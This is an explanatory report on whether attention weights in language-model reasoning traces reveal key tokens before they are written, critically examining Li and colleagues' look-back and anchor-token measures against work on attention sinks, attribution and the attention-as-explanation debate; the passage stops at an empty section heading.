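# Whether attention patterns in chain-of-thought reveal key tokens before a language model writes them

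## How a model writes a reasoning trace, and the claim about attention

Attention is the part of a language model through which earlier text influences what the model writes next. For every token (a word or a piece of a word), the model computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point, which anyone running the model on their own machine can read. In October 2025, Li, Dong and colleagues reported a pattern in these weights in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, which they revised for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). When a model reasons step by step, some of its attention reaches further back than usual at certain points. At the same point or one token later, the model tends to write a token that much of the later text draws on. They interpret this as preparation, in which the model gathers what it needs and then writes the important token. Whether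 the weights support that interpretation depends a good deal on the order in which a model does things.

### One token at a time

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of an imaginary model that reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the model picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then it calculates new probabilities from the longer text. If it picked "all", it now assigns 0.77 to "the", 0.17 to "your", 0.04 to "our" and 0.02 to "of". It repeats these steps until it picks a special token that ends the response. This process is called autoregressive generation, and the usual architecture for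 it is the decoder-only transformer.

The second choice is less open than the first, and token entropy puts a number on the difference. If *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to candidate *v* for position *t*, on the basis of everything before *t*, then

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

With natural logarithms, the first list has an entropy of 1.21 and the second 0.71. The entropy would be 0 if the model were certain of the next token. Most tokens in a reasoning text have low entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that the minority with high entropy often act as forks, where choosing a different token leads the reasoning down a different path. The paper also attributes to these tokens nearly all of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

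The loop produces a reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought, when the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Users first got such traces by putting worked examples into the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that current models write them by default because developers train them to. One problem that Li and colleagues analyzed comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Raymond has 40 jewels, Aaron has 5 more than half of Raymond's total, Siobhan has 2 fewer than Aaron, and the question is how many Siobhan has. The small model Qwen3-4B-Base halves 40 to get 20, adds 5 to get Aaron's 25, subtracts 2 and answers 23.

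Once the model has written "25", that number is part of the text, and the model can draw on it like any other part. Zhang, Lin and colleagues considered it unclear how much traces influence answers, and studied the question in *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025). In three smaller models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, they found that writing out the reasoning consistently improved the answers, and that the answer tokens put substantial attention on the trace tokens.

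### Layers, heads and hidden states

Every token has its own column in the model. The transformer chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) describes how a column starts at the bottom with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The vector passes up through a stack of layers, 12 in some models and 96 or more in others, and each layer adds something to it. The vector after a given layer is the hidden state of that position at that layer. In the lower layers, the hidden state mostly represents the token the model has just read. Near the top, it usually represents the next token, because training pushes the model to predict that token. A final step turns the top layer's hidden state into the list of probabilities.

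A layer has two main parts, a feedforward network and attention. The feedforward network transforms each position's vector independently. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads in parallel, eight in the original transformer, each with its own learned matrices and therefore its own pattern of attention weights.

A head computes three vectors from the hidden state at each position *t*: a query *q*<sub>t</sub>, a key *k*<sub>t</sub> and a value *v*<sub>t</sub>. To find out how much position *t* should take from position *s*, the head multiplies the query of *t* with the key of *s* (a dot product) and divides by the square root of *d*<sub>k</sub>, the length of these two vectors, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

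$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_k}\right)} \quad \text{for } s \le t, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = 0 \quad \text{for } s > t$$

The share α<sub>t,s</sub> is the attention weight that position *t* gives to position *s*. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to the hidden state of position *t*. The zero on the right comes from the causal mask. In training, the model receives the whole text at once, so without the mask it could predict the next token by copying it. The mask sets all scores for later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

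### Reading an attention matrix

Partway through the jewel problem, a model might write the four tokens "Half of 40 is". If the scores in one head at the last position are 1, 0, 2 and 0.5, their exponentials are 2.72, 1, 7.39 and 1.65, which add up to 12.76. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of 0.21, 0.08, 0.58 and 0.13. The other rows below come from similar invented scores.

| Position and input token | Weight on "Half" | Weight on "of" | Weight on "40" | Weight on "is" | Next token |
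|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "Half" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "of" |
| 2, "of" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | "40" |
| 3, "40" | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0 | "is" |
| 4, "is" | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.13 | "20" |

A row shows how much weight one position puts on each token. The position of "is" puts most of its weight on "40" and a little on "Half", which would make sense for a head that helps with the halving. A column shows how much weight one token receives from each position. In the column of "40", the only later position puts 0.58 on it. The softmax makes every row add up to 1, but columns have no such constraint, so a token can receive a lot of weight or almost none.

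The columns are also biased toward early tokens, partly because the positions just after them have few others to attend to. "Half" receives 0.73, 0.42 and 0.21 from the three positions after it, an average of 0.45, which makes it look important. But position 2 could divide its weight between only two positions, and position 3 among only three. A real trace has hundreds of tokens, and every head in every layer has its own matrix, so any study of attention has to summarize them. Li and colleagues compute one number per position from the rows and another from the columns.

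### The timing rule

The last column of the table matters most for what follows. The model can compute the row for position *t* only after it has picked token *t*, because it computes the query at *t* from that token. Its output at position *t* is a prediction for token *t* + 1. Row 4, for example, takes "is" as its input and helps to pick "20", but it had no part in picking "is".

Token entropy is offset by one step in the same way. The column at *t* − 1 produces the probabilities for token *t*, and therefore the entropy of that choice, so the model's uncertainty over "is" belongs to row 3, the row of "40". If attention and entropy are plotted along the same trace and both peak at the same token, the model chose that token before it computed the attention row that peaks there. The matching peaks therefore don't show that the model looked back because it was unsure what to write there.

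The attention row at position *t* can first affect token *t* + 1, but it can also affect tokens much later in the trace. Later positions may attend to *t* and pick up the information its heads gathered there.

A shift of one position matters for the pattern that Li and colleagues report. If attention reaches far back at *t* and the important token is at *t* + 1, the look back came early enough to help pick that token. If both are at *t*, the model had already picked the token before it looked back. Their main statistic counts the two cases together. A similar problem affects the small opening word, such as "So" or "Then", that often comes before the important token. They place this word at the attention peak and say the model looks back to generate it, but by the timing rule, the row that helped generate it is the previous one.

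None of this depends on when attention is measured. The researchers let the model finish its response, then ran the prompt and response through it again to collect the attention matrices. Apart from rounding, this gives the same rows that the model computed while writing, because the causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones.

### The claim and its two wordings

Li and colleagues sort attention heads by how far back they look on average. Short-range heads look at nearby tokens within a phrase and further back where a new phrase begins, so the distance follows a sawtooth pattern. Li and colleagues track this pattern with windowed average attention distance (WAAD), which is how far back the short-range heads look on average from a position, with every distance capped. A look-back peak is a position where WAAD is higher than at the positions around it. In the long-range heads,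 a few tokens receive attention from much of the later text. Future attention influence (FAI) is the average attention that a token receives from later tokens through these heads, and tokens with high FAI are called anchor tokens.

Li and colleagues claim that anchor tokens tend to fall on a look-back peak or just after one. They interpret this as a two-beat rhythm, and call the beats "preplan" and "anchor". On the first beat, the model retrieves context from further back and writes an introductory token, which opens a new phrase or step. On the second, it writes the anchor token, which the later reasoning keeps returning to. They add that the model may already have planned its key point by the time it writes the introductory token, and may write that token first only because fluent prose calls for one.

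*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* makes a weaker claim in its ICML version than it did in October 2025. The October abstract called attention "a mechanistic blueprint of reasoning itself" and the rhythm a "mechanism". The ICML abstract calls attention "a natural substrate for interpreting LLM reasoning" and the rhythm a "regularity". The revised paper also denies treating attention maps as unbiased explanations or as a full causal account. It presents the rhythm as a regularity that is useful for credit assignment, which means deciding which tokens of a response should get more of the reward in training, and not as a complete theory of how language models reason.

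Elsewhere in the revised text, though, they still write that FAI reflects a capacity that "causally governs the model's planning and execution rhythm". The lay summary that accompanies *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* on the conference site also describes some tokens as ones that "act as planners". A regularity could be real and help in training even if no planning took place, so the weaker claim does not settle whether the stronger one is true.

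### From attention to planning

Inferring planning from attention weights requires at least four premises. In this report, a "key token" is one that matters for the rest of the reasoning by a stated measure. Li and colleagues use FAI as that measure.

1. A look-back peak marks the retrieval of earlier content.
2. Such peaks precede key tokens more often than the structure of the text alone explains.
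3. What the model retrieves helps to determine the key token.
4. The model represents the key token ahead of time, and this shapes the tokens before it.

The end of the jewel problem shows how much each of these requires. After working out that Aaron has 25 jewels, the model writes "So, Siobhan has 25 - 2 = 23 jewels". Suppose a look-back peak falls on "has" and the key token is the "25" right after it.

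Premise 1 then requires that the heads at "has" actually carry information over from the earlier passage about Aaron. A large weight on a distant token could have other causes. Premise 2 is statistical. In worked arithmetic, a phrase like "So, Siobhan has" leads up to a number regardless of what happens inside the model. If attention also tends to jump back wherever a phrase opens, peaks and key tokens will appear next to each other for that reason alone. Premise 2 therefore requires them to appear together more often than these two tendencies would produce.

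Premise 3 is a causal claim, so counting attention peaks cannot establish it. If it is true, replacing the retrieved 25 with a 35 inside the model should cause the model to write "35".

All three could be true and premise 4 still be false. The model might write "So, Siobhan has" as a stock opening, with nothing in its hidden states representing Aaron's 25, and look back to retrieve that number only once it reaches "has". Conversely, a model could settle on "25" early and show no look-back peak.

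Every autoregressive model trivially represents a token before writing it, because the top of the column at "has" must already favor "25" for the model to pick it. Premise 4 has to mean something stronger, that the model represents "25" while it still has "So" or "Siobhan" to write, and that this representation affects those words.

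## What a large attention weight shows

A large attention weight shows only that a single head, at a single position, gave much of its weight to an earlier token. Checking whether that token mattered for what the model wrote next requires a definition of "mattered" that does not depend on attention. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a common definition, under which a token influences a piece of text if removing the token would substantially change the probability that the model writes that text.

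### Why weight is not influence

A head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and then adds the results, so a token whose value vector is close to zero contributes almost nothing, however large its weight. In the jewel problem, suppose a head at "has" in "So, Siobhan has" divides its weight among three earlier tokens. The example uses invented numbers and value vectors with two components, though real ones have many more.

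| Earlier token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × vector | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the text | 0.70 | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.042, 0.056) | 0.07 |
| "25" | 0.20 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |
| "Aaron" | 0.10 | (4, −3) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.50 |

The first token has the largest weight but contributes the least. FAI averages raw weights, so from this position it would assign the first token 3.5 times as much influence as "25".

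Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would fix the ranking in the table. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits this kind of correction to Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), and *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) builds it into a comparison of 67 models. But a token's effect on the output also depends on the direction of its value vector and on what other heads add. Suppose that a larger second component leads later layers to make "25" a more likely next token. Then "25" adds 0.8 to that component, while "Aaron" subtracts 0.3. Another head might subtract 0.8 from the same component and cancel the effect of "25". Or it might add a second 0.8, and then switching off either head alone could change very little.

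Information about a token may also have moved to other positions. By the time the model writes "So, Siobhan has", the period after "25 jewels" may carry the number 25. A head could then retrieve the number by attending to the period, without putting any weight on "25".

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about what attention weights show comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which tested simpler models on eight text classification datasets and two question-answering tasks. Its firm conclusions concern LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word. In the models tested, a single attention layer then weights the words and combines them into a decision.

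In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace expected a good explanation to agree with other measures of importance. They compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each input word, and with the effect of leaving a word out. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients. The weights often did not correlate with the gradients, although the gradients agreed well with the leave-one-out effects.

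They also expected an explanation to be exclusive, meaning that very different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test this, they shuffled the attention weights in trained models, and then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights easily and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

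Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results as convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without using the part of the network that normally computes them. A classifier that reduces a 179-token film review to one number can reach that number in many ways, so it is unsurprising that other weights also work, and this does not make the actual weights meaningless.

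Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests. They first forced the models to weight all words equally. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, by less than 0.01. Attention made so little difference on these datasets that they could not settle the question, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them. Next, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs. On one dataset, hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less extreme.

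For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbors, and gave it a fixed set of attention weights for combining the words. If the LSTM's weights are arbitrary, they should not particularly help another network. In the last test, a stricter version of the adversarial search, they trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible, and it largely succeeded. They then gave this model's attention weights to the simple network as well. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

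| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia records | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It performed far worse with the adversary's weights, except on the anemia records. So the LSTM's original weights carry information about which words matter, even though a model can reach the same predictions with different weights.

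The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and thought this should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. They distinguished faithful explanations, which describe how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which only have to make sense to a reader. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers to see how the predictions changed. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important a part of the input is but is not a "fail-safe indicator".

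None of these results transfers directly to a model that writes reasoning traces. If anything, the problem is harder there, because a token can affect the output through many more routes. An LSTM classifier has one attention layer right before its output, while a transformer has dozens, each with many heads.

### Learning which heads to rely on

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe simply averaging attention weights across heads as unreliable, because earlier tests had found attribution by attention accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. One reason is that an average mixes heads that attend to relevant tokens with heads that attend to seemingly unrelated ones. In their example, the small model Phi-3.5-mini read a report of a football game and answered a question about the shortest field goal by one of the kickers. Head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25",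 the three distances that the answer mentions, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns how far to rely on each head. They take a set of example texts, remove random parts of the input and record how the probability of the model's response changes. Then they fit one coefficient θ<sub>l,h</sub> for each head *h* in each layer *l*, so that the score

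$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{l,h}\,\text{Attn}_{l,h}(s)$$

predicts the effect of removing part *s*. Attn<sub>l,h</sub>(*s*) is the attention that the head gives to *s*, averaged over the tokens of the response. Plain averaging is the special case where all coefficients are equal. Once AT2 has the coefficients for a model, it can score a new response from its attention weights alone, with no further removals.

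AT2 performed about as well as methods that remove parts of the input anew for each response, with a fraction of the computation, and it worked even where plain averaging was quite inaccurate. One of the two settings, tracing a model's final response back to parts of its reasoning trace, is close to this report's subject. In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to cut unimportant passages from the material a model had to read, and its answers improved.

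AT2 is probably the best evidence that attention weights can reveal influence, but its coefficients are fitted to the effects of removing text, which attention weights alone don't measure. Li and colleagues instead group heads by how far back they typically attend and give every head in a group the same coefficient. Selecting heads this way gave better training results than averaging over all heads, but a head's typical distance doesn't measure how much the model's output depends on it. Fitting AT2 coefficients for Qwen3-4B-Base and checking whether they pick out the same tokens as FAI would be a fairly direct test.

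### Words that steer a reasoning trace

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, compared attention and influence in reasoning traces. They deleted one earlier word at a time and recomputed the probabilities for the next word's first token. They called the deleted word a pivot word if the deletion changed which token was most probable and the token the model actually wrote was the most probable one either before or after the deletion.

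Pivot words can look trivial. In one trace, the most likely word after "While they are not a" was "complete", at 14.4 percent. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered "complete" to 8.5 percent and made "significant" the most likely word, at 12.1 percent. When the leading candidates are this close, a small change can reorder them, so a pivot word for one token may not matter much to the argument. When asked, the models often answered that deleting a pivot word would not change the next word. Annotators reviewed 150 pivot words for which Qwen-3.5-4B had given this answer and judged 87 percent of them superfluous to the reasoning step.

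In the same model, pivot words received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, depending on the benchmark, while other words received at most 0.75 times the average. So on average, the words that affected the next token received more attention than the others.

Attention worked much less well as a way to choose which words to suppress. Jiang and colleagues tried to improve models' reasoning by suppressing misleading words in the prompt. To suppress a word, they set its key and value vectors to zero in every layer and regenerated the response. The word then contributes nothing directly, though later prompt tokens still carry information from it. Suppressing the 5 percent of prompt tokens that had received the most attention lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks in all four models, by 0.7 to 2 points in three of them and by 10.6 points in Gemma-3-27B. Their own method measures how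 much deleting each prompt word changes the probability of the whole response, then suppresses the most influential word that the model itself classifies as irrelevant. This raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.9 points.

The attention rule's failure is ambiguous, though, because suppressing words that a model needs also lowers its accuracy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is what happened. Another comparison in their results is more informative about weight and influence. On the word problems of GSM8K, Qwen-3.5-4B solved 72.3 percent with nothing suppressed and 72.6 percent without the most-attended 5 percent of tokens. It solved 44.2 percent when they suppressed only the word with the greatest measured influence, often a number the calculation needs. Gemma-3-12B's scores under the same three conditions were 86.5, 87.2 and 67.9 percent. In these two models, the tokens with the most attention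 were mostly not the ones the answers depended on. In Gemma-3-27B, however, suppressing the most-attended tokens cut the score from 91.6 to 76.1 percent.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens attract attention regardless of their meaning. Xiao and colleagues (2023) found that language models put a disproportionate share of attention on the first token of a text, and called such tokens attention sinks. Mutisya and Mugane (2026) summarize Xiao and colleagues' proposed explanation in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. The softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. When no earlier token is relevant, the head puts the surplus weight on a token where it does no harm. The first token suits this because every later position can attend to it.

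*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reviews later work that ties sinks to a few components of the hidden state with enormous values. These values hardly vary with the input and seem to act as a constant rather than carry information about the token. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites another proposal, that sinks keep the representations of different tokens from becoming too similar in long texts. These explanations are compatible, and under any of them, a large weight on a sink doesn't show that the model needs that token's content.

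Tokens without content can receive most of a model's attention. Mutisya and Mugane measured how NLLB-200, a translation model, attends to the source sentence as it writes the translation. Across four African languages, 83 to 91 percent of the attention went to tokens without content, nearly all of it to the end-of-sentence marker. When they removed those tokens and rescaled the remaining weights, their measure of how evenly the model spreads its attention rose from 36.7 to 70.7 percent. The percentages don't carry over to the models that write reasoning traces, which have a different architecture, but tokens without content can distort any statistic based on raw weights in the same way.

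The problem also affects later tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures where attention goes in Mistral-7B, excluding the sink and pooling all 1,024 heads. Content tokens at least 65 positions back received 18.4 percent, and function tokens at the same distance received 17.3 percent. The attention to those function tokens didn't match any of the uses that the analysis tested for, such as copying or finding the matching bracket. The paper interprets these tokens as keeping the softmax's denominator at the size the model is adapted to. It calls them "anchors", although Li and colleagues use that word for nearly the opposite, tokens that later reasoning builds on.

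Sinks could affect the measures of Li and colleagues in two places. One is the formula for sorting heads, which averages the distance to all earlier positions, including the first, weighted by attention. A head at position 300 that puts half its weight on the first token and half on the previous token has an average distance of 150. It could easily be placed in the long-range group, even though the only content it takes is from the previous token.

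WAAD caps each distance, at 10 tokens in the paper's analysis, but a rise in WAAD is still ambiguous. If the short-range heads move 0.3 of their weight from the previous token to the first token of the text, WAAD rises by 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. It rises by the same amount if they move that weight to a number 20 tokens back that is needed for the next step. A look-back peak may mark a retrieval or a moment when these heads contribute little. Recomputing WAAD without the first token would show how many peaks depend on attention to that token.

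### Punctuation and boundaries

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* notes that commas, periods and line breaks also consistently attract high weights across several layers and heads. Li and colleagues suggest that the model uses these boundaries to summarize the preceding text and pass the summary to later steps.

Adler and colleagues measured the effect in Llama models in September 2026. Boundary tokens, such as punctuation marks and line breaks, received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens. The evidence suggests that boundary tokens are not just substitutes for the first-token sink. The positions that attend to boundary tokens are not the ones that attend to the first token. Boundary tokens also have ordinary values in the hidden-state components associated with sinks, with a median size of 0.71 against 0.73 for content tokens.

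Punctuation may still store summaries, and Chauhan and colleagues tested this idea by intervention. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then they set hidden states to zero, one layer at a time. Punctuation is necessary at a layer if the answers fail when the periods and question mark are zeroed, and sufficient if the answers survive when everything else is zeroed. It was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of the DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's. Part of the GPT-2 result may be trivial, because the prompts end in a question mark and the model has to produce its answer from the last position.

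A second experiment avoids this problem. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the hidden state of the first period in one prompt with the hidden state of the first period in another. For example, they gave the period after "Dave is nice" the hidden state of the period after "Ben is purple". If periods store summaries, the model should now answer as if the prompt had been about Ben. In the DeepSeek model, the share of such answers was around 20 percent at most layers but about 60 percent at layer 4. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had little effect on Gemma. So a period can carry the content of its sentence in some models, but testing Li and colleagues' explanation would require a similar experiment on the Qwen model they studied.

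*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) provides weaker evidence for a special role. At a distance of 80 tokens, inserting extra commas into a text lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, while inserting random tokens lowered it by 0.029. But random tokens also garble the text, so commas might do less damage simply because they are less out of place.

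A single comma may therefore have a high FAI for at least two reasons. Later steps may be drawing on a summary stored there, or the comma may only be getting the extra attention that commas usually get. The method of Adler and colleagues can help show how unusual the comma's attention is. For each head, they average the attention from each kind of token to each other kind over a large body of text, then use these averages to predict the head's attention in a particular text. What remains after subtracting the prediction depends on the context. Heads that earlier studies had linked to learning from the context ranked near the top by the size of this remainder, as did some that track position. Li and colleagues compare tokens of all kinds on one scale, so a comma and a number with the same FAI count equally as anchor tokens, even if that value is ordinary for a comma and exceptional for a number.

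## Look-back peaks and introductory tokens

The first premise behind the planning claim is that a look-back peak shows the model retrieving earlier content. Testing this premise requires the exact definition of a peak, because Li and colleagues calculate their measure from only some of the model's attention heads and cap the distances used.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no supervised instruction tuning that could complicate the patterns. The model received a prompt to reason step by step, and its responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes already probable tokens somewhat more likely. The statistics cover 70 randomly chosen GSM8K problems. The plots show the jewel problem, chosen because its correct response was the shortest. The analysis uses only the response tokens' rows in the attention matrices from the extra pass over the finished text, although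 these rows can put weight on the prompt.

### Sorting heads by distance

For each head *h* in layer *l*, Li and colleagues compute a mean backward distance over the set *R* of response positions:

$$d^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{t \in R} \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{t,s}\,(t-s)$$

The inner sum is the average distance from position *t* to the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention, and the outer sum averages this over the response. A head that always splits its weight evenly between the current token and the previous one has a distance of 0.5. If it splits its weight evenly between the current token and the token 100 positions back, the distance is 50.

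They rank all heads by this number and call the 30 percent with the shortest distances local and the 30 percent with the longest distances global. They then average the attention matrices within each group. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*), so each group has about 346, and neither measure uses the remaining 460 or so.

In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) sorted heads by the shape of their attention patterns rather than by distance. In Qwen3-8B's solution to a logic puzzle, many later tokens attended to the newly derived premise "Gary is round" through one head, while another head copied the premise from one place to another. These two heads could have the same mean distance, so distance alone does not show what a head does.

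The short-range heads probably aren't fully specialized either. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* divides Mistral-7B's attention into twelve uses and reports that 1,005 of the 1,024 heads spread their attention over several of them. The median head put only 23 percent of its non-sink attention into its main use. A head in the short-range group can therefore sometimes attend to distant tokens, and WAAD depends on this.

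### How WAAD produces a sawtooth

With ᾱ<sub>t,s</sub> as the average weight in the short-range group, the windowed average attention distance is

$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar{\alpha}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

Li and colleagues set *W* to 10, so a token 10 or more positions back counts as 10 positions back. Without the cap, tokens late in a response would tend to score higher because they have more distant tokens to attend to.

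Suppose the short-range heads at a token inside a phrase put 0.6 of their weight on the token itself, 0.3 on the previous token and 0.1 on the one before that. Then

$$\text{WAAD} = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$$

At a token that opens a phrase, they might put 0.2 on the token itself, 0.2 on the previous one, 0.3 on a token 6 positions back and 0.3 on a token 40 positions back. The cap turns the 40 into a 10:

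$$\text{WAAD} = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5.0$$

WAAD values form the sawtooth when plotted along a response. Li and colleagues illustrate it with the phrase "by the way". At "by", the neighboring words belong to a phrase that has just ended, and the heads attend further back. At "the", the heads can attend to "by", and the two words make "way" easy to predict. WAAD therefore starts high, drops within the phrase, and jumps again when the next phrase begins.

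The formula does not produce this shape by itself. If the heads spread their weight evenly over the current phrase, WAAD would be 0 at the first token and then rise. A high start means that the heads attend to tokens outside the phrase.

The evidence that WAAD peaks fall on phrase openings is mostly visual. Li and colleagues show the pattern in plots and color-coded responses, but they don't mark phrase boundaries independently and count how many peaks fall on them. They also don't state how far WAAD must rise to count as a peak.

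The training experiments use a different rule to select introductory tokens, the size of the change in WAAD from one token to the next, |WAAD<sub>t</sub> − WAAD<sub>t+1</sub>|. If WAAD runs 0.5, 5.0, 0.5 over three tokens, the token before the peak scores 4.5, the same as the peak itself. Some of the "introductory tokens" in these experiments may therefore be the last tokens of the previous phrase.

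### Peaks without retrieval, and retrieval without peaks

Li and colleagues describe the introductory token as a "lookback summary" on their conference poster. A WAAD of 5.0 is much less specific, as these invented rows show.

| Weights of the short-range heads | WAAD | Distance without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 at distances 0, 1, 6 and 40, with a needed number 40 back | 5.0 | 14 |
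| The same weights, with a sink 40 back | 5.0 | 14 |
| The same weights, with the sink 400 back | 5.0 | 122 |
| 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 at distances 0, 1 and 8 | 5.0 | 5 |

The first row could show real retrieval. In the second and third, the distant attention weight falls on an attention sink. In the last row, the heads look back no more than eight tokens, which is hardly long-range retrieval, although they might still be getting useful information from those tokens.

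Retrieval can also happen without a peak. WAAD excludes the long-range heads and the 460 or so in the middle, which may well be the ones that retrieve earlier content. Averaging over the short-range heads also hides anything that only a few of them do. If one of the 346 heads moves all of its weight from the current token to a number 40 tokens back, WAAD rises by 10/346, or about 0.03. About 35 heads would have to do this at the same position to raise it by 1. A tall peak therefore reflects a shift across many heads, which seems more typical of a general change at a phrase boundary than of a few heads retrieving one number.

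Sorting the heads partly protects WAAD from sinks. The distance used for sorting has no cap, so a head that often attends to the first token gets a high value and drops out of the short-range group. Suppose the response tokens are on average 200 positions from the start. A head with a mean distance of 10 can then put at most about 5 percent of its weight on the first token on average. But it could put half its weight there at one position in ten and none at the other nine. If that half would otherwise have gone to the current token, the head's own WAAD would rise by 5.0 at that position.

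The drawback of this protection is that idle heads may end up in the long-range group, as mentioned earlier. These points all follow from the definitions, and no published study seems to have recomputed WAAD without the first token or checked how many of the heads that Li and colleagues call global are idle. However, several related measurements suggest that the problem is real.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used nearly the same mean distance to compare heads in GPT-2 small. They excluded attention to the first token as uninformative. That token received 57 percent of the attention on average, and over 97 percent in some heads. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao and colleagues averaged attention over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens and found that more than half of the last token's attention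 often went to the first token in every layer except the bottom two. If Qwen3-4B behaves similarly, a typical head would have a mean distance above 100 at 200 tokens from the start, and the heads in the short-range group would probably come largely from the lowest layers.

To test idle heads, Sok and colleagues switched off single heads in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In all three models, removing a head that put much of its attention on the first token hardly changed the score. Such heads were concentrated in the deeper layers. Pruning Qwen3-4B by 12.5 percent, starting with the components that relied most on the first token, lowered its average accuracy on eight tests only from 0.649 to 0.643.

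They did not rank the heads by distance or examine reasoning traces, but Li and colleagues' formula would put such heads in the long-range group. Including them may do limited harm to FAI, because a head with 95 percent of its weight on the first token has only 5 percent left for all other tokens. It mostly lowers the FAI of all response tokens and has less effect on their ranking.

What the short-range heads contribute when they attend to content matters more for premise 1. The Mistral-7B study provides indirect evidence from novels. For each of the five largest uses of attention, it turned the attention of the 16 heads that accounted for most of that use into simple rules for predicting the next token. One rule was to copy whatever had followed the current word at the attended position. The rules improved a forecast based on word counts when they used heads that attended to content at least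 65 tokens back, but added almost nothing when they used heads that attended to the current token, the previous one or the next few back.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* concludes that local attention gathers information the model might use, which is compatible with some kinds of preparation. The rules also test only for direct copying, but a model could retrieve a number and then calculate with it. Still, the finding gives little reason to expect that the heads behind WAAD are the ones that retrieve the content of the next step.

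### Entropy at the peaks

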